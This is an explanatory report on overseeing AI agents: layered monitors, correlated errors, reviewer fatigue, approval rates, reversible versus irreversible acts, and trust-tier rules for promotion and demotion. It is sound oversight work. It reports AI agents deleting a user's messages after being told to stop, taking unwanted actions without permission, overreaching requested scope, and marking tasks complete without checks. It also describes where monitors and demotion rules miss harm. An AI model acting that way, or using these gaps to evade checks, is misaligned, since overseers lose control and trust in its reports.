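A second monitor that uses more computing can recheck what the first one flags. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and clears 95% of the false ones, about five false alarms and 0.8 real ones remain each day. Precision rises to 14%, and review takes less than an hour. But the two monitors together catch 81% of harmful runs, compared with 90% for the first alone. Anthropic measured the same kind of loss when it added a second pass to its classifier. The second monitor reads about 100 runs a day instead of 10,000, which can save a lot of computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this arrangement for classifiers that screen a model's output for policy violations, and cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1%.

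Grouping alerts by run saves little work when each false alarm has a separate cause. If a monitor judged single tool calls and wrongly flagged 0.4% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for its classifier, the refund agent's 40,000 daily calls would produce 160 false alarms. If these were independent, they would fall in about 159 different runs. Grouping helps more when one oddity triggers several alerts, as when an agent keeps retrying a payment. It can also improve reviewers' judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer the whole batch, so that she can evaluate related actions together. However, she then has to wait for the batch and may overlook one bad step among many good ones. Staff could also group alerts by cause and dismiss those for several hundred kettle-recall refunds in one decision,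 but they would then also clear any fraudulent claims among them.

Sampling means reading some runs at random, whether or not the monitor flagged them. It is a poor way to find rare harm, since a clerk who read 100 random runs a day would find a harmful one about every 100 days. But it can reveal harm that the monitor never flags, which reviewing alerts cannot. The company can find more harm with the same amount of reading if it samples more heavily from risky runs, such as large payments, but it then learns less about ordinary ones.

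### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Adding monitors works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each flag 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones, and the company acts only when both flag the same run. If their errors are independent, 0.01% of harmless runs trigger both monitors, which leaves one false alarm a day and a precision of about 45%. If they err on exactly the same runs, the second monitor changes nothing.

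Between these extremes, the share of harmless runs that both monitors flag is f² + ρ × f × (1 − f), where f is the false-positive rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With f = 1% and ρ = 0.21, the share is about 0.22%, so the company gets 22 false alarms a day instead of one. Precision falls below 4% if the monitors' misses are equally correlated. A correlation that seems modest has such a large effect because independent monitors would rarely flag the same harmless run.

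The figure of 0.21 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured the average correlation between the errors of ten language models used as judges. The ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. None of the models was monitoring an agent, so the correlation between two monitors could be higher or lower.

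Buying the second monitor from another company may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared flaws, because an event nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which is closer to the case of two monitors in sequence, compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The two kinds tended to err on the same cases, and passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

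A human reviewer can also miss the same dangerous actions that a monitor misses. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the classifier missed 116 of 1,053. The human testers saw the same commands and refused only six of those 116. Adding their refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Monitors are more likely to make different mistakes if they read different evidence. At the refund company, one monitor could compare the customer's letter with the policy, and another could compare the harness log with the payment provider's ledger. A lie in the letter can't affect the ledger check. For the same reason, Anthropic describes its classifier, which never sees the agent's reasoning, as complementary to a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

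### The reviewer as part of the detector

An alert prevents nothing if the reviewer dismisses it. The whole system's detection rate is therefore the monitor's true-positive rate multiplied by the share of real alerts that the reviewer recognises. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and the reviewer recognises half of those, the company catches 45%.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured how often human reviewers approve actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which overreached in this way. In one group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved 46% of those seven. In another group, people decided on all 18 actions,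 spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of the overreach. Rules that participants set in advance protected them even less, mostly because they chose "ask me" for four rules in five and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when asked. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant might have welcomed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third of the people who were asked about every action let the assistant read private messages, which nobody had asked it to do.

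More time seems to help reviewers catch defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a silent defect, one that the visible checks didn't reveal. They fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect, since they rated it at four or five out of five in 79% of the missed cases.

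Catching one failure didn't keep people alert for long either. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the drop is worrying for a clerk who would see more than 100 false alarms between real alerts. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore all alarms if precision was low, even when they had time to investigate every one.

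A better display may speed up review without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge answers from an agent that browses the web. Some started with an ordinary trace, and others with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the ordinary trace, participants judged 73% of answers correctly in just under four minutes each. With the new interface, they were slightly faster and judged 77% correctly, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, but they were more confident in those mistakes with the new interface. A row of green check marks, some of them wrong, may have added to their confidence.

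All three experiments used staged work, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on such tasks. Professional reviewers with real money at stake may do better. But errors were far more common in these tests than one in 10,000, which should have made them easier to watch for.

### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier report by Anthropic. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests if one in 10,000 were harmful, so neither rate shows that users are careless. A high approval rate doesn't show that the agent is trustworthy either, because a user who approves everything without reading it would have the same rate with a dangerous agent as with a safe one.

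The rate also leaves out every action for which users have turned the prompt off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The remaining prompts aren't a fair sample of what the agent does. An average approval rate is also a poor guide to how people treat dangerous requests. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action approved 88% of requests to call the airport but 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling.

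Interviews and incident reports help explain why people approve so much. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do, for example because it named a script without showing its contents.

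Some users may be changing how they supervise agents as they gain experience. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to be watching the agent instead of approving each action, which can work only if they notice problems in time.

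To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, a company has to give them cases whose answers it already knows. Anthropic did this with its planted commands. The refund company could plant one obviously bad run among its alerts each week and count how many the clerks catch. This would take ten minutes a week and let the clerks see realistic cases more often.

### Time to detection and time to harm

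Time to detection runs from the harmful act until a person or program recognises it as harmful, including any time an alert waits for a reviewer. Time to harm runs from the same act until nobody can prevent or undo the damage. An alert can prevent the damage only if detection and response together take less time than the time to harm.

False alarms delay detection because real alerts wait in the same queue. One clerk working eight hours a day can read 48 of the refund company's 101 daily alerts. The backlog grows by 53 a day and reaches about 1,600 after 30 days. If the clerk reads alerts in order, a new alert then waits more than a month, even if the monitor raised it within a second.

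How soon an action causes harm depends on the action. If the payment provider sends refunds to the bank at midnight, the company has until then to cancel a bad one. An email that reveals a customer's address causes harm as soon as the recipient reads it. Software can spread harm faster than any team can review it. Resilient Cyber reports that compromised versions of LiteLLM, a software package, were downloaded almost 47,000 times in the 46 minutes they were available.

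### Checking after, during or before

A company can shorten the time to detection by moving the check closer to the act, but an earlier check costs more.

| | After the run | During the run | Before each act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | Later runs | Later steps in the same run | The act itself |
| Delay for the agent | None | None, unless the monitor halts the run | Every checked act has to wait |
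| Computing | One reading of the finished trace | Repeated readings of a growing trace | One check for each act, usually with earlier steps as context |
| Cost of a false alarm | A reviewer's time | A halted run and a reviewer's time | A blocked act, then a retry or a wait for a person |

Checking earlier takes more computation, and the extra amount grows quickly with the length of the run. If a monitor rereads the whole trace after every step, a run of n equal steps requires n(n + 1)/2 units of reading instead of n. That is 10 units instead of 4 for a four-step refund, and 1,275 instead of 50 for a 50-step coding task. Providers can reduce the computation by storing the results of earlier readings. Anthropic's second pass, for example, reuses almost all of the first pass's work because its input differs only in the final instruction.

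Delay adds up in the same way. If each check takes one second, a refund that needs four checks takes four seconds longer, and the customer won't notice. A coding agent that makes 1,000 checked calls takes about 17 minutes longer.

Checking during a run also requires a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

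When a check runs before each act, false alarms affect the agent and its user. At Anthropic, most false alarms lead to one retry and take no human time, because the agent can try another route. But a person may never see a real alert handled this way unless the agent reaches the limit on repeated refusals.

### Reversible and irreversible acts

Companies can check some of an agent's actions beforehand and others afterward. Anthropic lets its coding agent edit files inside a project without the classifier because users can review those edits later in version control. If they find a bad edit, they can restore an earlier version of the file. But if the agent publishes a password, the user can change it but can't undo what others did with it in the meantime.

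A late alert therefore helps with reversible acts, since the time to harm is long. The refund company can cancel unspent store credit even a week after the agent issued it by mistake. But if the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, an alert one minute later is too late to prevent the disclosure. The alert can still prompt staff to warn the customer and stop the agent from repeating the mistake, which matters if the cause is a fault that affects every run.

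*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to the impact of the act. Logging and later verification may be enough for low-risk steps, while payments, deletions and external messages generally need a preview or explicit approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds reversibility as a separate dimension and describes a gate that blocks some acts, allows others automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate's reliability depends on how its designer classifies acts. If the designer labels "send email" as harmless because most emails are, the gate will let through an email that leaks an address, but if the designer labels it as dangerous, reviewers will again get too many prompts.

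The company can also make some actions reversible. Agents can write drafts instead of sending messages, or move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. The refund company could hold every payment above 200 dollars for a day to give its clerks time to review the alerts. If one refund in fifty is that large, 200 customers a day would wait so that the company could stop, at most, about one bad payment. The hold would also be useless if the clerks were more than a day behind on the alerts.

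Even a reversible act becomes harder to undo as more work depends on it. If an agent saves a false rule to its memory on Monday, deleting it that day is easy. By Friday the agent may have paid dozens of refunds under that rule, and some customers will have spent the money.

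## How trust tiers grant and withdraw autonomy

A company that can't check every action in advance has to decide which ones its agent may take unchecked. Trust tiers base that decision on the agent's record. Most published schemes are proposals, with little reported evidence of how well they work.

### Capability, permission and trust

Capability is what an agent can do, permission is what it is allowed to do, and trust is the grounds for giving permission. An agent that issues refunds can pay 5,000 dollars as easily as 50, since the two payment requests differ only in the amount, but the company can limit it to 50. If the company raises the limit after a month of correct payments, that record is its reason for trusting the agent with more.

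Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, while a far more capable one may have to ask before every step. Their five levels describe the user's role. For the refund agent, with a clerk as the user, the levels might look like this:

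| Level | User's role | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles the request and asks the agent to look up the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the request and asks the clerk whether a photo shows real damage |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but needs the clerk to sign off large payments |
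| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the clerk can only read the log or shut it off |

Feng and colleagues also propose a test to find an agent's level. A tester runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adds approvals, advice and closer collaboration until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help needed to reach that rate determines the level. However, the amount of help an agent needs reflects its capability, so the test can't determine how much freedom a company should allow it.

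Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction into a procedure for their employer, ExxonMobil. Reviewers rate a system's capability from C1, for a model that returns a result when called, to C5, for one that could run an entire operation. Permission levels run from A1 to A5, and the capability rating sets the highest one the reviewers may consider. At A2 the agent only advises, at A3 it acts under supervision, and at A4 it pursues a goal without approval for each step. If the risk at one level is unacceptable, the reviewers consider a lower one, and if even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

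ExxonMobil has deployed two systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out whole repairs (C4) but works under supervision (A3), because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3) but only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well. In both cases the company limited permission because of the harm a mistake could do, so a good record alone wouldn't necessarily justify a higher level. Zheng and colleagues report no results from either deployment, so the cases don't show whether the company chose the right levels.

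### From levels to transition rules

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes two agents with identical credentials, one that started work yesterday and one that has completed 200 sessions over three months with good results. Software that checks only credentials treats them the same. A list of trust levels doesn't help, because it doesn't specify what evidence would justify promoting the experienced agent.

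The same level number means different things in different schemes. Level 2 is close collaboration in Feng and colleagues' scheme and advice only in Zheng and colleagues' scheme. In *The Digital Apprentice*, it is the highest level, at which the agent acts alone under continuous monitoring. A vendor's claim that its agent is "approved for level 2" is therefore meaningless without the name of the scheme.

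A state machine can supply the missing rules. It consists of a set of states, in this case the tiers, and rules for moving between them. A tier system needs four things:

- an evidence window, which is the stretch of recent work that counts towards a decision
- a promotion threshold, which the agent's results must reach before it can move up
- a demotion trigger, which moves it down
- a gap between the two thresholds, so that the agent doesn't switch back and forth

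Suppose clerks correct 1.5% of the agent's refunds, mostly for small mistakes, and the company assesses the agent on windows of 1,000 refunds. A window will contain 15 corrections on average, but chance alone will often produce 11 or 19. If the company promotes the agent below 1.5% and demotes it above 1.5%, the agent will keep changing tiers even though its behaviour hasn't changed. If the company instead promotes it below 1% and demotes it above 2%, fewer than one window in ten will qualify it for promotion, and fewer than one in ten will trigger a demotion.

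Engineers call this effect hysteresis. Its drawback is that an agent whose results fall inside the gap keeps its current tier. If the refund agent earned its promotion when clerks corrected 0.9% of its refunds, and that rate later rose to 1.9%, it would usually keep its tier despite making about twice as many mistakes.

### AWS's four tiers

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* gives an unusually complete set of rules for moving agents between tiers. Each agent receives a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions, and the score determines its tier.

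| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter from below | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0–40 | None (every agent starts here) | Read and list data |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write data, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

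To move up, an agent must score five points above the floor of the next tier and stay there for the whole window. It moves down as soon as its score falls below the floor of its current tier. An agent with a score of 73 could therefore be in T2 or T3, depending on whether it came from below or above.

The score is a weighted average of accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each) and efficiency (15%). Suppose the refund agent scores 60 for safety and 90 for everything else. Its total is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 84, well inside the "trusted" range. To prevent good results elsewhere from hiding a safety problem, AWS also sets a separate minimum for safety and immediately demotes any agent that scores below it. AWS gives no figure for this minimum, so it is unclear whether the refund agent would be demoted.

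A window of 50 actions is also far too short for some agents. The refund agent makes four tool calls per run, so its window would cover about twelve refunds, or less than two minutes of work. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, nearly every window would contain no harmful runs. A busy agent would need a window of days or weeks. AWS offers its weights and tier boundaries as a starting template.

The design is stronger on enforcement. A gateway outside the agent's process checks every tool call against the current tier and hides tools that the tier forbids. If one agent delegates work to another, the action gets the lower of their two tiers, so an agent on probation can't gain permissions by asking a trusted agent to act for it. Staff can also block all tool calls with a single emergency policy.

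Human judgement affects an agent's safety score through rejections. If operators reject 30% of the actions the agent proposes, its score can't exceed 70. The cap protects against a bad agent only if the operators are paying attention. At the 97% approval rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code, the cap would be 97 whether or not users had read the prompts.

Another problem is whether an agent should keep its tier after it changes. AWS tests each new version before release, and one unauthorised tool call in a hostile test blocks the release. But AWS doesn't say whether a version that passes inherits its predecessor's tier. Feng and colleagues propose a stricter system of autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer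 would have to renew it after any change, although a minor update might get a faster review.

AWS sells the services this design runs on and reports no results from using the design. The post shows how a company could build trust tiers, but it isn't evidence that they make agents safer.

### Trust in a skill or in an agent

AWS assigns one tier to the whole agent, whereas *The Digital Apprentice* and *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) assign one to each skill. The latter uses four levels. At "shadow" the agent drafts actions but never carries them out, and at "assist" a person approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled" the agent acts while a person checks a sample, and at "full" it acts freely, subject to later audit. A sales agent could have full autonomy to judge whether a caller is a likely customer but be allowed only to draft contract terms during the same call.

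The argument for separate tiers is that success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. Ten thousand correct refunds for mugs are little evidence that the agent can judge a damaged antique. A single score would also hide the agent's failures with antiques. If one refund in a thousand were for an antique and the agent got only those wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 99.9%.

Separate tiers slow promotion, because each skill needs its own record. If the company required 1,000 refunds before promoting any skill, the agent would handle enough for mugs within days but, at ten a day, would need about 100 days for antiques. The company also has to decide where one skill ends and another begins. If it defined skills too narrowly, most would never have enough evidence for promotion.

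Some problems affect every skill. If a hostile message has taken control of the agent, its good record with mugs is no reason to keep trusting it with them, and AWS's rule of demoting the whole agent makes more sense. A change of model can also affect everything the agent does. A company could therefore promote each skill separately but demote the whole agent when a problem might affect its other skills too.

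Larsen and Moghaddam also require human approval for some actions whatever the agent's record, including legal commitments and refunds above a set amount. Theirs is a position paper, and they haven't tested the design. Their only rule for moving a skill between levels based on results is a demotion after a severe failure.

### Who decides on a promotion

Under AWS's rules, a sufficiently good score promotes an agent. *The Digital Apprentice* uses a score too, but only to decide when a skill qualifies for promotion, and a person must then authorise it. Its main measure is the correction rate, ρ, the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. A skill qualifies when

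ρₜ < ρₜ₋₃ and ρₜ ≤ τ

where ρₜ is the rate in the current window, ρₜ₋₃ is the rate three windows earlier, and τ is a limit that the company sets. If the company has a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough of the outputs must also pass that.

Taken literally, this rule would never promote a faultless agent. If the refund agent needed no corrections three windows ago and needs none now, its correction rate hasn't fallen, so it doesn't qualify. A company that used the rule should stop requiring improvement once the rate is low enough.

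The correction rate also measures something different after a promotion. While clerks check every refund, the rate fairly estimates how often the agent makes mistakes they can recognise. Once they look only at exceptions, every unseen mistake counts as a success. The rate can then fall while the agent gets worse, and a demotion trigger that depends on it may never fire. One remedy, suggested by Larsen and Moghaddam's "autonomous-sampled" level, is to keep checking a random sample and calculate the rate from that sample alone.

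Requiring a person's authorisation makes someone accountable for the agent's new permissions. That person may also know things that the score leaves out, such as a plan to change the refund policy next week. Authorising promotions takes little work, since an agent with ten skills and three promotions per skill needs only 30 decisions, compared with 10,000 a day if a clerk approves every refund. However, a manager who sees only a high score and an "approve" button may add nothing. *The Digital Apprentice* warns that a low correction rate can reflect an inattentive reviewer as easily as a competent agent, and recommends planting test cases to find out which.

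If demotion has to wait for a person, a failing agent keeps its permissions in the meantime. Larsen and Moghaddam let a simple program lower a skill's level after a severe failure, but only a person can raise it. No language model may edit the field that records the level, because an agent that could edit it could promote itself without earning the promotion.

Sato also requires human approval for every promotion, but lets operators automate a demotion only if its urgency is "advisory", the mildest of three grades. The draft reserves the most urgent grade for events such as a policy violation that ends a session, and a person must approve those demotions first. An agent in slow decline could therefore lose its permissions overnight, while one that had just broken a rule would keep them until someone answered the alert. AWS's immediate demotion seems better, since operators can restore the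 permissions the next day if the alarm was false.

### Outcomes or behaviour

A tier system can score an agent on its results or on its behaviour. The company cares about results, but they can take a long time to arrive. A fraudulent refund may look correct until a bank or customer complains weeks later. Sato's draft instead scores behaviour that the harness can record immediately. Like Sharif's log format, it is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard, with a stated expiry date of 24 November 2026.

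| Measure | Weight in the overall score | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 30% | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches the permission system's decisions |
| Judgment | 25% | Whether it asks people for help at the right moments |
| Effectiveness | 20% | How often it reaches its stated goal |
| Precision | 15% | How rarely it has to reverse its own actions |
| Adaptability | 10% | Whether it changes its approach after a refusal |

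Each measure runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. The system can recommend a promotion only if all five measures have reached their thresholds over at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and the agent has had no serious failure in the past 30 days. The overall score can't trigger an automatic change, because an overconfident agent that finishes its work could have the same average as a cautious one that often has to undo its work.

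The scores also fade when the agent is idle. For effectiveness, the distance from 0.5 must at least halve every 30 days, so a score of 0.9 falls to 0.7 or lower after a month without work. This prevents an agent from relying on an old record. However, the draft contradicts itself about scores below 0.5. It forbids any score from rising without new evidence but also says that a low score improves towards 0.5 over time, which would let a bad agent repair its record by doing nothing.

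The judgment measure could discourage agents from asking for help, which is the behaviour it is supposed to reward. If a person approves an agent's request for help within 30 seconds, the default rule counts the request as trivial and lowers the agent's score. In Yan's experiment on permission prompts, people who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. With reviewers that fast, nearly every approved request would lower the agent's score, and the system would favour agents that asked less often.

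These measures can also miss harm. Suppose the refund agent refunds a customer 60 dollars for a lamp the customer never bought. The agent is confident, the permission system allows the payment, the session reaches its goal, and nobody reverses the refund. The run improves the agent's self-assessment and effectiveness scores and leaves the other three no worse. Behavioural measures are useful early signs of trouble, but a company still needs to check later whether the payments were correct.

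*Soei* bases promotion on evidence for the agent's own claims. For example, before an agent could run a group of cooperating coding agents, at least 95% of the tasks it marked complete would need a check made after the last edit. In the 45 sessions behind the proposal, all by one developer, only 42.2% of the tasks marked complete (136 of 322) had such a check. Even that figure probably overstates the agent's reliability, because the software recorded that a check had run but not whether the code passed.

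### A simulation of promotion and demotion rules

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, used a simulation to compare rules for changing an agent's level. Most of their rules rely on a readiness score:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

T is trust, S is stability and R is risk, each between 0 and 1. For an agent with T = 0.68, S = 0.76 and R = 0.16, the score is 0.340 + 0.228 − 0.032 = 0.536. Boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scores into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, so this agent is at level 3.

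The main rule in the study promotes agents slowly and demotes them quickly. An agent rises one level after three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the upper boundary of its current level. If its score falls by more than 0.10 in a single step, it drops immediately to the level that the new score supports. Otherwise, it stays at its current level.

Under this rule, two agents in the same condition can have different levels. An agent already at level 3 stays there with a steady score of 0.536, but one that rises from level 0 with the same score stops at level 2, because it needs 0.55 to reach level 3. The rule also makes promotion to level 5 impossible, because that promotion requires a score of 0.85 and even an agent with perfect trust, perfect stability and no risk scores only 0.80.

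The researchers generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 steps each. At step 40, trust and stability dropped suddenly and risk rose. Conditions began to improve at step 60. Every rule received the same sequences.

| Rule | Steps from the drop to a demotion | Steps from the start of recovery to a promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Never changes | Never changes |
| Main rule, using trust alone | 0 | 15.1 |
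| Main rule, using risk alone | 0 | 2.3 |
| Symmetric rule (three scores in a row to move either way) | 2 | 17.1 |
| Main rule, using the full score | 0 | 10.7 |

The main rule demoted agents immediately and restored some of their authority an average of about six steps sooner than the symmetric rule, though the two rules were equally fast in about two-thirds of the sequences. The drawback of the faster recovery was that, on average, 56% of the main rule's promotions after step 60 came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48% for the symmetric rule. Using risk alone gave the fastest recovery, but 24% of its promotions came while the agent was still degraded.

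The researchers then varied the settings one at a time. Raising the promotion margin from 0.03 to 0.07 lengthened the wait for a promotion from 9.2 to 12.6 steps, and requiring four good scores instead of two lengthened it from 9.5 to 11.7. Different weights in the score gave waits between 10.0 and 12.6 steps, with no consistent pattern. Raising the drop required for a demotion from 0.05 to 0.15 didn't affect recovery. It didn't affect the speed of demotion either, but only because every simulated drop was large enough to trigger a demotion at all three settings.

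The main rule failed when conditions worsened gradually. When the same decline was spread over 5, 10 or 20 steps, almost no single fall exceeded 0.10, and the rule demoted the agent in only four of the 100 five-step sequences and in none of the longer ones. With a ten-step decline, agents under this rule spent an average of 18.2 of the 20 degraded steps at a higher level than their score supported, compared with 0.8 after a sudden drop. The symmetric rule averaged about ten steps in both cases. Leaving the level fixed did slightly better than the main rule, at 17.9 steps, because the main rule had promoted a few agents just before the decline.

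Suppose the refund agent is at level 3 with a score of 0.60, and the score falls by 0.05 a week. After six weeks it is 0.30, which supports only level 1, but the agent is still at level 3 because no weekly fall was large enough to lower its level. AWS's rule avoids this by comparing the score with the tier's floor. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a similar check to their own rule, though they haven't tested it.

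The simulation contained no AI agent, and its levels carried no actual permissions. The researchers judged excess authority by the same readiness score that the rules use, so they couldn't test whether the score reflects how safe an agent is. Their results show how the logic of promotion and demotion works, including the failure under gradual decline, which follows directly from the rule. The waiting times depend on invented signals and would probably be different for a real agent.

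### How people extend trust in practice

Most people who use agents have no formal tiers and decide for themselves how closely to supervise. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, the source of the earlier figures for experienced Claude Code users, the share of sessions run entirely on automatic approval doubles from about 20% to over 40% by around a user's 750th session. Interruptions nearly double too, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's reprint of the study.

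Anthropic attributes both rises to a change in how people supervise, but other explanations could contribute. People who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, so those who remain would be more trusting. Experienced users also attempt harder tasks, which may need more correction. And users may interrupt just to add a detail, so an interruption isn't always a sign of vigilance.

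Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, on complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but they depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so they can't replace a demotion rule that works without the agent's cooperation.

Anthropic also found that people give agents less autonomy than the models could handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Anthropic compared its data with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In practice, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work lasted about 45 minutes.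 The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures human working time and the other the agent's. Part of the gap may also be sensible caution about leaving an agent alone with tasks it fails half the time.

The evidence on growing trust comes from a single coding product, Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic analysed individual tool calls and couldn't reconstruct longer sequences, so it couldn't tell from those calls whether a company had gradually given a refund agent, for example, more freedom.

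Since the study, Anthropic has made this gradual process less important for its users. In August 2026 it announced that auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions in place of the user, would become the default for several Claude Code plans. New users on those plans now start by giving the agent a degree of autonomy that many earlier users granted only after hundreds of sessions. Their trust is based on Anthropic's tests of the classifier rather than their own experience with the agent.

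### Withdrawing and restoring access

Developers sometimes withdraw an agent's permissions without a formal tier system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and gave to some of its own staff. During this limited use, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

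OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to be less likely to take unwanted actions without permission. It also added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more visibility and control. After these changes, it restored limited access. OpenAI reports that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, although this is its assessment of its own model.

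In a score-based system, a demoted agent normally regains its tier by building up good results. OpenAI's model couldn't do that while nobody was using it, so OpenAI had to justify restoring access with tests and with changes to the model and its supervision. A milder demotion creates a similar problem. If AWS's rules moved the refund agent down to T1, it could only read orders, and reading them perfectly wouldn't show that it could make payments safely. The company could instead let the agent draft refunds while clerks made the payments, as Larsen and Moghaddam do at their "shadow" level, and compare its drafts with the clerks' decisions.

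## What a clean record proves about future behaviour

Trust tiers rely on an agent's past runs to predict its future behaviour. How strongly a clean record supports a promotion depends partly on how many runs people have checked, and partly on assumptions that more runs of the same kind can't confirm.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a share p of the refund agent's runs is harmful, and one run's outcome has no effect on another's. The chance that n checked runs are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. The boundary is the value that solves

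(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure.

Doctors use the same shortcut. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero, or when an operation they perform hasn't yet gone badly wrong. They recommend it for more than 30 cases, so the first row of this table uses the exact formula.

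| Checked runs, all clean | Failure rates ruled out | Harmful runs a day at that limit | Days needed at 200 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Above 14% | 1,400 | Less than 1 |
| 200 | Above 1.5% | 150 | 1 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 10 | 15 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 1 | 150 |

Only checked runs count as evidence. The refund agent completes 30,000 runs in three days, but if clerks check 2% of its runs, they need 150 days to check 30,000. At ten minutes each, the checks take 33 hours a day, full-time work for about four clerks.

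To have a good chance of passing, the agent also has to be much safer than the limit being tested. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, 30,000 checks will find three harmful runs on average, and the agent has a 5% chance of a clean record. Even an agent ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. An agent can still pass after one harmful run, but the total number of checks required rises from 30,000 to about 47,000.

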